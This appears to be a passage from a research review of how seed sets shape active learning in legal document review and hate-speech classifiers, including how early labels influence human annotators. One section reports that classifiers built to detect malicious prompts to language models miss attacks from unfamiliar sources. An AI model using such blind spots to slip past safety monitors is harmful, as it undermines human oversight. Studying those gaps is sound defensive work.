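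Cormack and Grossman chose the first document in three ways: the top relevant result of a keyword search, a relevant document picked at random, or an artificial document made from the wording of the request. In Matter 203, where 1,000 random seeds had worked badly, these methods reached 75% recall after 3,800, 4,300 and 4,100 documents respectively. Across 211 topics from legal matters, news stories and other collections, Cormack and Grossman found little if any difference between the methods beyond chance.

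Cormack and Grossman add that chance variation between runs was much larger than any systematic difference between the methods, and that some of that variation came from which document the run started with. So no method of choosing the first document was reliably better, but the particular document chosen could still make a review noticeably faster or slower.

The borrowed documents may also have helped the software recover from a poor start. Cormack and Grossman suspected that changing the random set each round helped the review reach different aspects of a topic, much as random jumps can free a search from a local minimum. Performance seemed to get worse when they borrowed 1,000 documents instead of 100. They thought this might be because a larger sample varies less from round to round, although the lopsided ratio of relevant to irrelevant examples could also explain it.

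A few reviews failed badly, finding almost nothing beyond the seed. For several topics with few relevant documents in one test collection, human searchers found those documents but the software did not. Cormack and Grossman argue that such failures are easy to spot and that the user can start again with another document, but they leave open how the software could detect the failures on its own.

Evidence from a 2016 research competition is mixed. *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) reports scores, measured as the value at which recall and precision are equal, of 0.71 for a fully automatic method and 0.67 and 0.51 for two methods with human help. People's judgement about where to look therefore brought no visible advantage, though Grossman and colleagues say chance may have distorted the comparison. According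 to Mahoney and colleagues, however, a team that tried several manual seed sets in the same competition found that the starting conditions did affect the outcome.

### A missing kind of document

These totals don't show whether a review systematically missed one kind of document. A review with 75% recall misses a quarter of the relevant documents, and the missed ones could all be of the same kind.

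Cormack and Grossman gave an example in their 2014 paper to show that random sampling can cause this problem too. A collection holds 1,000,000 emails, of which 10,000 are relevant, and 100,000 spreadsheets, of which 1,000 are relevant. A random sample of 1,100 documents will contain about 1,000 emails, ten of them relevant, and about 100 spreadsheets. On average one of those spreadsheets is relevant, but the average hides the risk. Each document in the sample has a 1 in 1,100 chance of being a relevant spreadsheet, so the chance that the sample contains none is

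(1 − 1/1,100)^1,100 ≈ 0.37.

Cormack and Grossman say that the sample would "as likely as not" contain no relevant spreadsheets, which slightly overstates the 37% chance. In that case, the software would be trained on about 100 spreadsheets, all irrelevant, and might learn to treat all spreadsheets as irrelevant. Tripling the sample to 3,300 documents would reduce the chance of missing every relevant spreadsheet to 5%.

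The example is a fair answer to the claim that random seeds are safe, but it is less useful as a defence of keyword seeds. A search for terms that appear in spreadsheets could find the relevant ones, but a search for phrases that people use only in emails would always miss them. Cormack and Grossman's main defence is that such a bias is hard to imagine lasting through continuous active learning. Once the relevant emails run out, reviewers need to come across only a few relevant spreadsheets for the software to start looking for more.

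In *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015), Cormack and Grossman simulated reviews of topics with several facets, meaning identifiable categories of relevant material, and measured recall for each. Continuous active learning efficiently reached high recall on every facet, as well as overall. This subgroup recall is the measurement that bears most directly on blind spots, and the result is the best evidence that a thorough continuous review does not leave out whole categories, although it covers only the categories they measured.

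*FOMO* (2021) compares the topics found by a classifier trained on random documents with those found by a simulated continuous active learning review. Both methods reached about 80% recall, and there was no evidence that the non-random selection significantly affected which topics appeared among the relevant documents found. *Is there something I'm missing?* (2020) reports that the 314 relevant messages missed in the continuous active learning experiment contained 92% of the topics, so the misses were spread widely rather than concentrated in a few subjects.

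Topic coverage is much easier to achieve than subgroup recall, because finding one document is enough to cover a topic. If 30 relevant documents discuss a topic and the system has only a 10% chance of finding each, it will still find at least one 96% of the time. That may be enough in a lawsuit, where a single email can prove that a meeting took place. But a forum that catches only one in ten comments of some hateful kind would pass the same test despite a serious gap in its moderation.

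### When the seeds did matter

Mahoney and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of seed sets, training almost 115,000 models on four collections from real legal matters. They chose seed sets of 500 documents in five ways: at random, with two methods based on lawyers' keywords, and with two that first sorted the documents into clusters. They combined each way with six rules for choosing the next documents, 250 at a time, and measured how much of the collection people would have to review to reach 75% recall.

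The seed set usually had a modest effect that faded over the rounds. The effect was largest when the software chose the top-ranked documents. Mahoney and colleagues concluded that users of continuous active learning should think carefully about their seeds, which is close to the opposite of Peck's remark.

Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Cormack and Grossman counted the relevant documents that people had read. Mahoney and colleagues also counted those that the classifier would flag if training stopped after a given round, so they were partly testing the classifier itself. With top-ranked selection, the classifier at first trains mostly on documents like those it already recognises. This will hurt lawyers who stop early and rely on the classifier, but may never affect those who keep reading.

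The choice of seeds also mattered more in the collection with the lowest prevalence, 3.6%. Keyword and cluster seeds beat random ones there in the early rounds, even when all the later documents were chosen at random. But 3.6% is more than fourteen times the prevalence in Matter 203, and the random seed set still included about 18 target documents. The experiment shows that starting with few target documents slows a review down, but it didn't test starting with almost none, which caused the problems in Matter 203.

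Guha and colleagues worry that a lawyer could deliberately choose a bad seed set. Their example is based on a real patent case in which Qualcomm, without using TAR, failed to produce 21 damaging emails from the mailing list of an industry standards group. They argue that if Qualcomm had used TAR, its lawyers could have filled the irrelevant half of the seed set with emails from other mailing lists. The software might then have learned that mailing-list emails are irrelevant, and under some selection rules it would never have selected the important ones for human review.

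They consider this less likely with continuous active learning, but still possible. If the review starts from an email about the patent, it will turn up other discussions of the patent, but mailing-list emails may rank low for a long time, and the lawyers might stop before reaching them.

Whether they would stop too soon depends on the stopping rule. Suppose the review has found 3,000 relevant documents and read 1,500 irrelevant ones when the obvious cases run out. Under the rule that Grossman and Cormack recommend, people keep reading until the irrelevant documents exceed 4,000, so they read about 2,500 more. If any of the 21 emails rank among those, someone will find them, and the new labels will probably raise the scores of the others. If all 21 rank lower, the review will miss them. Under this rule, reviews that find more relevant documents search further down the ranking, so a hidden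 group is most likely to be missed when there is little else to find.

Guha and colleagues call for more evidence on how seed documents affect continuous active learning. Most existing evidence comes from simulations, because few clients will pay for the same review twice. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (O'Halloran et al., 2024) examines an exception in Irish litigation, where human assessors carried out two continuous active learning reviews of the same documents. But the reviews used different software and methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the first documents.

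### Finding documents and deploying a classifier

The legal evidence is reassuring about one task, finding most of the relevant documents in a fixed collection. In continuous active learning, the classifier only decides what people read next. Cormack and Grossman point out that the software discards it after each batch and trains a new one, and that how well it would have sorted any other documents is irrelevant. A low score delays a document but doesn't reject it, and the document can still move up the ranking while the review continues. People also read every document the review identifies as relevant, so they correct the classifier's false alarms as they go.

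An oversight classifier, by contrast, decides on new comments or outputs, mostly without anyone reading them, and the forum keeps using it after the labelling has stopped. If it gives a low score to some kind of threat, every threat of that kind goes through. This is closer to TAR 1.0, where lawyers train a classifier and then rely on it, and where the first documents and the stopping point mattered much more.

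One collection in Mahoney and colleagues' experiment contained 277,412 documents, and the task was to find 75% of the privileged ones. At their best, top-ranked selection and uncertainty sampling required people to review similar shares of the collection, 13.6% and 13.2%. Top-ranked selection reached its best result after 148 rounds, when people had labelled 37,500 documents and the classifier flagged only about 100 more. Uncertainty sampling reached its best result after 25 rounds and 6,750 labels, and its classifier flagged the remaining 30,000 or so documents for review. The choice of method might not matter to a law firm, since the amount of reading was nearly the same, but it should matter a great deal to a forum that needs a working classifier and can collect only 7,000 labels.

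Cormack and Grossman also noticed informally that uncertainty sampling worked better than relevance feedback when training stopped well before the end of a review, while relevance feedback worked better for a review that continued. The method with the strongest record of finding documents is therefore not necessarily the best for training a classifier to deploy.

The legal results apply best to the labelled data. If a forum used continuous active learning on a month of old comments and kept reading until hateful ones became scarce, the results on facets suggest that its training set would include most kinds of hateful comment from that month. That would be a much better basis for a classifier than 50 comments found with a list of slurs. However, the forum would have to keep paying for labels long after the obvious cases ran out, and the next month's comments might include kinds of hate that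 the old ones did not.

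## Do pretrained language models remove the problem?

Developers now usually build text classifiers from a *pretrained language model*, one already trained on a huge amount of ordinary text. The model turns each comment into a list of numbers, its *representation*, and comments with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. Developers then *fine-tune* the model by training it further on labelled examples of the task.

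Pretraining could prevent lock-in. A classifier that counts words treats a coded insult and a slur as unrelated, but a pretrained model may represent them as similar because people use them in similar ways. Training on labelled comments with slurs might then raise the scores of comments with coded insults enough for uncertainty sampling to select some. Once people had labelled a few, the model might recognise the rest.

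### Learning from a few examples, or from none

The most encouraging evidence is in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022). They trained models to tell land birds from waterbirds in photographs where 95% of the birds appeared against the matching background, so a model could classify most of them correctly from the background alone. Under uncertainty sampling, a pretrained image model selected the mismatched photographs far more often than chance, and it needed a fifth as many labels as it did under random sampling to reach the same accuracy. Without pretraining, uncertainty sampling brought no benefit or made things worse.

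Tamkin and colleagues also tested a pretrained language model on Amazon reviews. Uncertainty sampling picked extra reviews from rare product categories, even though the model had no category labels. Accuracy rose only slightly, by about one percentage point on average and 2.5 points for the reviewers on whom the model did worst. *Plex* (2022) reports a similar advantage for pretrained image models, which needed 20% to 30% fewer labels with active learning than with random sampling.

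A waterbird in a forest gives the model conflicting cues, though, so it makes sense that the model is uncertain, whereas a hateful comment in unfamiliar coded language may give it no cue at all. Pretraining also didn't help active learning with satellite images or slides of tumour tissue, which look nothing like the photographs used in pretraining.

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when the training data contains no examples of a pattern. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the usual training data, it generally does if the two share most of their words, so a model can learn to rely on word overlap. That shortcut fails on the test sentences. For example, "the actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" doesn't imply "the manager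 saw the tourists."

Of the 393,000 training pairs, only 727 were clear exceptions to the shortcut. The best pretrained model got 77% of the test right, while models without pretraining got about 50%, no better than guessing. Tu and colleagues then removed the training pairs that most contradicted the shortcut. After they had removed 6.4%, most of the pretrained models were also close to guessing. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause this drop. Pretraining helped the models learn from rare examples, but did not let them work out a pattern they had never seen.

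The number of examples a model needs also varies a lot from test to test. When trained directly on sentences like the one about the manager, every model quickly reached 100% accuracy. On another test, in which swapping two words changed the meaning of a question, the models had trouble reaching 90% even with almost 12,000 examples. So a pretrained classifier may quickly overcome a gap in its seed set if the next batches contain the missing kind of example and that kind is easy to learn.

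### Leaving out every religion but one

In October 2026, Silcock and Löwe published the most direct test so far. They left known groups out of the seed set, used active learning to select the next 1,000 examples to label, and measured recall on the missing groups. Their classifier was DistilRoBERTa, a small pretrained language model.

One experiment used about 39,500 social media comments, of which 1.34% belonged to the target class, hate speech directed at a religious group. The seed set had 50 target comments, all attacking Muslims, and 50 random comments from outside the target class. It contained no hate against Jews, Christians, Hindus or other religious groups, which made up 63 of the 110 target comments in the test set. The experiment then added ten rounds of 100 labels, using labels people had already given instead of collecting new ones.

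The other experiment used AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. The target class was World and Sports articles together, reduced to 1% of the collection, and the target articles in the seed set all came from World. For comparison, Silcock and Löwe also ran both experiments with seeds drawn from the whole target class, though the AG News comparison had only World as its target. They repeated everything 25 times.

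They compared random sampling with eight active learning strategies:

- Least-confidence sampling is plain uncertainty sampling.
- BALD picks items whose predictions vary most when random parts of the classifier are switched off.
- Core-Set picks items whose representations are farthest from anything labelled.
- BADGE looks for a batch that is both uncertain and varied.
- Contrastive active learning picks items that resemble labelled ones but get different predictions.
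- Discriminative active learning picks items that a second classifier can easily tell apart from the labelled set. Silcock and Löwe also tried two class-balanced versions of it.

These are the average results after the last round, starting from the lopsided seed sets:

| Strategy | News: F1 | News: recall on Sports (missing) | Hate: F1 | Hate: recall on other religions (missing) | Hate: recall on Muslims |
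|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.41 | 56% | 0.13 | 17% | 49% |
| Least-confidence sampling | 0.73 | 90% | 0.06 | 2% | 10% |
| BALD | 0.68 | 87% | 0.10 | 9% | 23% |
| Core-Set | 0.69 | 90% | 0.10 | 16% | 30% |
| BADGE | 0.71 | 91% | 0.12 | 10% | 22% |
| Contrastive active learning | 0.70 | 86% | 0.12 | 14% | 20% |
| Discriminative active learning | 0.63 | 91% | 0.16 | 55% | 53% |
| Class-balanced, version 1 | 0.67 | 91% | 0.18 | 37% | 34% |
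| Class-balanced, version 2 | 0.72 | 90% | 0.14 | 12% | 29% |

In the news results, a few examples were enough, as an optimist would predict. Every active strategy led to a classifier that found at least 86% of the Sports articles in the test set, and a smaller share of the articles in World, the category the strategy had started from. Random sampling would turn up only about five Sports articles in 1,000 labels, but even it led to a classifier that found 56% of the Sports articles in the test set.

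Silcock and Löwe didn't run the same experiment without pretraining, so their result doesn't show that pretraining was responsible. Sports articles have a distinctive vocabulary, so a simpler classifier might also have succeeded, as Velipasaoglu and colleagues' did with stories about Nepal.

On hate speech, most strategies did worse than random sampling on the missing religions. Least-confidence sampling found only about one of the 63 comments about those religions (2%). Silcock and Löwe explain this as the missed cluster effect, already known from older kinds of model, with the labelled set growing mainly around hate against Muslims.

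The counts only partly support that explanation. Least-confidence sampling selected 69 target comments over the ten rounds. Only about 27 of them (39%) came from the missing groups, although these groups made up 64% of the target comments still available. But a random sample of 1,000 comments would include only about eight target comments from the missing groups, and the classifier trained on such a sample found 17% of those groups' target comments. Least-confidence sampling therefore collected roughly three times as many relevant examples but produced a much worse classifier.

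It also did badly with the fair seed set, finding 5% of the whole target class, compared with 6% with the lopsided one. The omission of other religions therefore doesn't explain most of its failure on this task. The other 931 comments it selected may have been mostly near misses, such as angry remarks about religion that fell just short of hate, and training on so many of them may have made the classifier reject nearly everything. Silcock and Löwe didn't test this.

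The effect of the seeds is easier to see in random sampling. The classifier trained this way found 49% of the hate against Muslims but 17% of other hate, although this gap may partly reflect how recognisable each kind is. Since the model had no part in choosing these labels, the gap seems to have persisted because a thousand labels were too few to fill it, rather than because of lock-in.

### How discriminative active learning chooses

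*Discriminative active learning* comes from Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Discriminative Active Learning*. Their idea was that a labelled set covers the data well if nobody could tell its members from the unlabelled ones. The method trains a second classifier, the discriminator, to do exactly that. It then selects the item x with the highest value of

P(unlabelled | Ψ(x)),

where Ψ(x) is the main classifier's representation of x. If the discriminator is sure that a comment comes from the unlabelled pool, the labelled set probably contains nothing much like it.

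Suppose the forum has labelled 50 attacks on Muslims and 50 random comments, and the pool contains an attack on Hindus. The main classifier might give it a score of 0.02, so uncertainty sampling would not select it. The discriminator doesn't use that score, so it can still select the attack for labelling if no labelled comment has a similar representation.

A batch chosen all at once could be full of near-identical comments that all look new, and labelling them all would be wasteful. Silcock and Löwe therefore chose each batch of 100 in 20 steps of five. After each step, they added the chosen comments to the discriminator's labelled examples and trained a new discriminator. They needed no human labels between steps, because the discriminator is trained on which comments have been chosen for labelling, not on the labels themselves.

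On hate speech, the method selected 101 target comments, 94 of them about the missing religions. Recall on those religions reached 55%, closing the gap with the 53% for Muslims. The comparison between groups matters because any classifier can raise its recall by flagging more comments of every kind.

Why it worked so well is less clear. Core-Set also picks items unlike the labelled ones without using the classifier's scores, yet it selected few target comments and did no better than random sampling on the missing religions. Silcock and Löwe do not explain the difference. Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz had pointed out that Core-Set picks too many items from sparse regions of the data, which may contain little besides outliers, while their own method should sample each region in proportion to its size.

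That could explain why Core-Set did poorly, but it makes the success of discriminative active learning harder to explain. A sample with the same proportions as the pool would contain about 12 target comments per thousand, and the method found 101. Something about the fine-tuned representation must have made hate against other religions look especially new to the discriminator, and this might not happen with a different classifier. In the original experiments, on images of digits and everyday objects, the method performed about as well as its rivals, and none of them clearly beat uncertainty sampling with large batches.

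It also wasted many labels on the news task, because most unfamiliar articles weren't in the target class. It found only 83 target articles and reached an F1 of 0.63, compared with 219 and 0.73 for least-confidence sampling. The class-balanced versions are meant to fix this by drawing partly on items that the main classifier already predicts to be targets. On the news task, 50% to 60% of those predictions were right, and version 2 found 335 target articles. On hate speech, only about 10% were right, and version 2 found 55 target comments, fewer than the original method did.

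### Why F1 hid the difference

On the hate speech task, F1 alone gave little reason to choose one strategy over another. Version 1 of the class-balanced method had the highest F1, at 0.18, but version 2, discriminative active learning, random sampling and BADGE were not significantly worse. Their recall on the missing religions, however, ranged from 10% to 55%.

F1 hid the missing religions because precision was low, staying below 20% for every strategy. At 10% precision, for example, raising recall from 50% to 100% lifts F1 only from 0.17 to 0.18. F1 often hides a missing group because the group is small, but these religions made up 57% of the target comments in the test set.

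The low precision also limits what anyone should conclude from the 55% recall. An F1 of 0.16 at that recall means that roughly nine in ten flagged comments were false alarms, so a forum couldn't remove comments based on the classifier alone. Some of those flags may have been reasonable, because Silcock and Löwe counted a comment as a target only if every annotator agreed that it attacked a religion. A hateful comment about Arabs and Muslims could be excluded because one annotator read it as an attack on an ethnic group.

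They used only two datasets, so they can't say why one task was so much easier than the other. They suggest that the news classifier separated its target class well enough to learn from the first few Sports articles, while the hate speech classifier never located its target class well. Hate against different groups may also have less in common than the single label implies. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) notes, for example, that immigrants are compared to parasites more often than women are.

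In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) measured how much such differences affect a pretrained model. They trained DistilBERT, a model similar to DistilRoBERTa, on hate speech against one group and tested it on hate speech against others. F1 often fell from above 0.70 to below 0.40, though most groups had several thousand training examples. The classifiers transferred best within a category such as religion, and especially badly from race or religion to gender and sexuality. The religions that Silcock and Löwe left out were therefore relatively close to the one they kept, and a seed set with no hate speech against women could leave a wider gap.

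Their experiment was also more extreme than most real projects, where a keyword search would probably find at least a few comments about other religions. They tested only one small model and stopped at 1,100 labels, so it's unclear whether the gap would have closed with 5,000.

### Earlier tests of different seeds

Some older experiments suggested that the choice of seeds hardly matters. In *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification* (2019), Prabhu and colleagues ran uncertainty sampling from three random seed sets and measured how much the selected texts overlapped. They compared FastText, a small neural network, with naive Bayes, a much older method based on word counts.

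On one collection of Yelp reviews, FastText runs with different seeds had 68% of their selected texts in common. Changing the seeds made little difference, since even runs with the same seeds had only 72% in common because of chance in training. Naive Bayes runs had only 14% in common with different seeds and 100% with the same ones. On questions from Yahoo Answers, however, naive Bayes runs with different seeds had 90% in common. Margatina and Aletras's summary of this study, that seeds made no difference, is therefore true only of FastText.

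The FastText result can't be evidence for pretraining, because the model wasn't pretrained. The experiment also didn't test what happens when a group is missing from the seeds. Its seeds were drawn at random from datasets with equal numbers of examples in each class, so different draws would usually include the same common types of text. By the end, the runs had used labels for 10% to 20% of each dataset. Silcock and Löwe's seeds all came from one part of a rare class, which is a much harder test.

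*Interpretable Active Learning* (Phillips, Chang and Friedler, 2017) reports a less encouraging result from models that used the records of 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would be arrested again within two years. The researchers created 150 random starting pools of 400 people and added 1,500 more to each by uncertainty sampling. For each racial group, they compared how often the model was confident about people in that group with how often it was confident about everyone else. Pools that started with a larger gap in confidence tended to end with a larger one, even after the labelled set had more than quadrupled.

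The link was fairly weak. Differences between the starting pools accounted for about 26% of the variation in the final gap for Black people, 24% for white people and 12% for Hispanic people. The three groups also ranked in the same order whichever pool the run started from, so much of the disparity must have come from the data or the model. Phillips and colleagues used logistic regression without pretraining, and they measured confidence rather than mistakes. Their result shows that a starting pool can have lasting effects, but low confidence is a different problem from a missed cluster, where the model is confident and wrong.

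Margatina and Aletras doubted that simulations like these could settle the question. They argued that tidy, balanced seed sets make active learning look better than it would be in practice, while carefully cleaned datasets may make it look worse, because their texts are so alike that a random sample already covers them well. They thought the second problem was probably larger. Silcock and Löwe address the first criticism better than the second. They used a rare target class and imbalanced seed sets, but they too relied on published datasets with existing labels.

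### Larger language models

Tests of safety classifiers built on models much larger than DistilRoBERTa suggest that size alone doesn't solve the problem, though larger models might represent unfamiliar cases better. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four language models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, to recognise malicious prompts. He combined 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts and left one source out of training at a time.

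When the training data included every source, the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. AUC is the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so the classifier misranked about one pair in 250. On sources missing from its training data, its AUC was 0.912, or about one misranked pair in 11. Across the four models, AUC fell by 8 to 16.5 points. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports larger losses for classifiers of this kind, with accuracy above 98% on familiar data and 15 to 99 points lower on unfamiliar data.

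These drops are probably larger than they would be if the training data left out only one kind of attack from an otherwise familiar source. The datasets also differ in format, and Fomin found that a classifier could identify a prompt's source 96.6% of the time. His classifiers could therefore have learned to associate certain layouts with malicious prompts. He also did not add labels from the missing source afterward, so the experiment measured the size of the blind spot at the start but not how long it would last.

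A developer can also skip the seed set and ask a large language model whether a comment is hateful. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four such models in September 2026 on sentences that were identical except for the group they named, so any difference in the answers had to come from the group. Each model scored above 0.95 on balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences. Yet one model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. For DeepSeek Flash, the gap was 4.4 points.

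In their explanations, the two models often classed a sentence about women as personal dislike but the same words about transgender people as an attack on a group. When Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic, the gap shrank only slightly, and the change could have been due to chance. The definition did not mention immigrants, and Hy4 missed 13 sentences about them that it had caught without the definition. Omitting a group from a written definition can therefore cause some of the same errors as omitting it from a seed set.

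The sentences were short and artificial, and all four models came from Chinese companies, so the figures may not apply to other models or to real comments. But they show that a classifier can have a blind spot even without labelled seeds. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports similar unevenness in Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, which had an F1 of 0.93 on content about Christians and 0.64 on content about straight people.

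Large language models can also choose which examples people label. In *ActiveLLM*, Bayer and Reuter (2024) used GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral Large to pick the training examples for smaller BERT classifiers. With few labels, this worked better than traditional active learning, and it helped other strategies through the cold start. A separate model doesn't necessarily share the blind spots of the classifier being trained, but it might have its own. If it classifies some hateful comments about women as personal quarrels, it may not select them for labelling.

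The NLP researchers surveyed for *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025) expect human labelling and active learning to remain important, so the problem will probably stay relevant. But none of these studies fine-tunes a large language model on a seed set with a known gap, lets it choose the next labels, and tracks recall on the missing group from round to round. Silcock and Löwe's experiment could be adapted to do this with few changes. Running it with and without pretraining would also show how much of the recovery on the news task was due to pretraining, and using seeds from a real keyword search would show how much of the failure on hate speech was due to the unusually lopsided start.

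## Do the first labels change how people label later?

Suppose a coded insult does reach one of the forum's labellers. If every hateful comment they have seen so far contained a slur, they may have come to think hate speech means slurs, and may mark the insult as harmless. The narrow seed set would then have narrowed the labeller's definition of hate speech as well as the range of comments the model detects.

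Early examples can affect later labels because people revise a category as they see cases, judge each case against the ones before it, rely on labels a model suggests, and write guidelines based on their first disagreements. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

### Revising the category

*Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) uses the term *concept evolution* for changes in a person's idea of the target class during labelling. Amershi's 2016 talk, *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, describes a test of how common this is. Nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times.

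People who label the same item twice contradict themselves about 25% of the time across the four language tasks in *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025). Careless slips should go in both directions about equally often, but six of the nine experts changed their labels significantly more often in one direction, which suggests that their idea of the category had changed. The test can't show whether the pages they had labelled caused this, since four weeks had also passed.

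In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues saw people change their minds about grading criteria within one session. Nine practitioners used a tool that turns a person's criteria into automatic checks on a language model's outputs. Most had the model extract names from 100 tweets, and they graded its answers as good or bad. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People work out the criteria they need for grading outputs by grading them.

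Drift can widen a definition to include a new kind of case, but only if people see such a case. It can also move their standards closer to what the model already does. Two participants at first rejected any answer containing anything other than proper nouns, but after seeing more answers they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes music students who trained a computer to turn gestures into sounds. Some of them changed their goals to suit what the system could learn. These observations come from small groups with no comparison group, so they show that drift happens but not how often it narrows a category.

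Lawyers have the same difficulty at the start of a case. In a white paper, the International Legal Technology Association (ILTA) describes a common criticism that TAR 1.0 may require experts to label both the training documents and the control set, which lawyers use to measure the software's performance, before they have pulled together what they know about the matter. If they later learn that an innocent-sounding nickname refers to the disputed deal, both sets will reflect their earlier understanding, so the measurements won't reveal the mistake.

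According to ILTA, a TAR 2.0 model "will eventually smooth over inconsistent decisions". That is plausible for scattered mistakes, but less so when reviewers change their minds about what is relevant. Continuous review shows reviewers documents they haven't read yet, so an email they marked irrelevant on the first day won't come up again unless somebody looks for it.

Cormack and Grossman are more optimistic. They conjectured that real reviewers' inconsistencies, which their simulations left out, would favour continuous active learning over the other protocols. Reviewers would see more relevant documents early, see similar documents together, and learn what relevant documents look like without reading many irrelevant ones. The second reason has some support, because people judge similar documents more consistently when they see them close together. But the early relevant documents also tend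 to resemble the seeds, so reviewers could just as well learn too narrow an idea of relevance. Cormack and Grossman left the conjecture for others to test.

### What came before

The same item can get a different score depending on when people see it. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 workers each scored five items, with two workers assigned to each of the 120 possible orders. The two weakest items scored lower the later they appeared, and the best item scored somewhat higher, so early scores were closer together. Workers were perhaps saving extreme scores for items they hadn't seen yet. People label the seed set first, so they may distinguish its items less sharply than later ones. This matters less if the labels are yes or no and most cases are clear.

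*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* also reports that judgements change with the order of the items. The arrangement of the questions can matter too. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which people called 40.0% of tweets offensive when they answered questions about hate and offensiveness on one screen, but 33.8% under one ordering of the two questions.

The share of target cases in a batch may itself affect how people label, and a batch chosen by the model can contain far more of them than a random one. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator reported that after scoring several highly subjective texts, they gave the next ones lower scores than they might have otherwise. If the same happens with hate speech, a coded insult that follows twenty slurs may look mild. But this is one annotator's remark, and the study did not vary the mix of texts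 to test it.

A change between sessions is easier to see. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked uses of antithesis in research papers, with "annoying" as one of the possible labels. Each annotator's items included 80 hidden repeats. The first annotator kept the same label for 61 of them and the second for 67. The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for papers from 2026 rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days, but was flat within each batch.

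The items came in random order, so this shift affected every group of papers about equally, and comparisons between groups were still fairly reliable. Active learning removes that protection because it doesn't select items at random. If labellers become stricter between the first round and the fifth, the stricter standard applies mainly to the kinds of comment selected late. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for similar shifts in the comparisons used to train reward models.

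### When the model suggests a label

Some labelling tools show people a model's guess and ask them to confirm or correct it. This encourages *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that measured this effect with 410 crowd workers. In the main part, five workers read each of 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York and chose which of 20 themes applied. Some worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4.

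Of the themes that GPT-4 suggested, 40% were chosen by a majority of unaided workers. Among workers who saw the suggestions, that share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the tool displayed them. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 excerpts to 19 in one version of the tool. The suggestions saved no time, although the workers felt more confident that they understood the task.

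GPT-4 also scored much higher against labels from people who had seen its suggestions in text form (average F1 of 0.79) than against the unaided labels (0.47), though its answers were the same. A forum that built its test set this way could conclude that it had fixed a blind spot when its labellers had only started to agree with the model.

The overlap figures show how readily people accept a theme that the model suggests, but a blind spot depends on whether they accept the model's label when it marks a text as harmless. If they do, random sampling becomes a weaker safeguard, because a labeller could see a coded insult with "not hateful" already filled in and confirm that label.

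Several studies found people more resistant to influence from a model's labels. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked a model's labels on ten tables of emissions data. The model's accuracy on the first three tables had no effect on how they handled the other seven, so they didn't seem to form a lasting impression of it, though they had a weak tendency to leave errors uncorrected. Students who labelled German tweets for *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) corrected many of the mistakes in a model's suggested labels. Amershi and colleagues describe two studies in which people labelled most accurately when they saw context and the model's prediction but not its uncertainty.

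However, *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) found that people produced worse annotations when they corrected the output of a parser, software that analyses grammar, than when they started from scratch. So having a right answer to check against doesn't always protect people from being swayed by a model's guess. Judging hate speech is probably closer to choosing themes than to reading an emissions table, so the more worrying results, from Schroeder and colleagues, are probably the better guide. Hiding the model's guess is an easy precaution, at least for random samples and test data.

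### Guidelines written around early disputes

Guidelines are usually developed by finding out where labellers disagree. Lecture slides from UMass recommend having labellers try the task, seeing where they disagree, revising the instructions and repeating. There is little alternative, because writing complete guidelines is often impractical even for concepts that seem simple, and gaps lead labellers to interpret the concept differently, as Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) point out in *Revolt*.

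But if every labeller marks coded insults as harmless, the guidelines won't include a rule for them, just as if they had never come up. New labellers then learn from the guidelines, so the omission can remain after the people who made it have left. It can also affect a language model prompted with the guidelines, as happened when Wang and Song's definition of hate speech left out immigrants.

Practice examples can have a similar effect. For *HateDay*, 36 annotators each labelled 100 posts from existing hate speech datasets before starting on 20,000 random tweets. Their extensive written guidelines should have limited the influence of those posts, but the annotators had still practised on datasets with known gaps.

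In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), the closest study of how early cases shape criteria, people used a tool called Attune to develop rules for scoring texts with a language model. One participant added the patient's age to a set of medical criteria after noticing that blood loss is more serious in children. The early checks and labels anchored all the later refinements. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), some themes became less common in people's criteria after they saw actual outputs, possibly because the outputs narrowed their attention. The study raises the question of whether this was genuine drift or overfitting to the examples they had seen.

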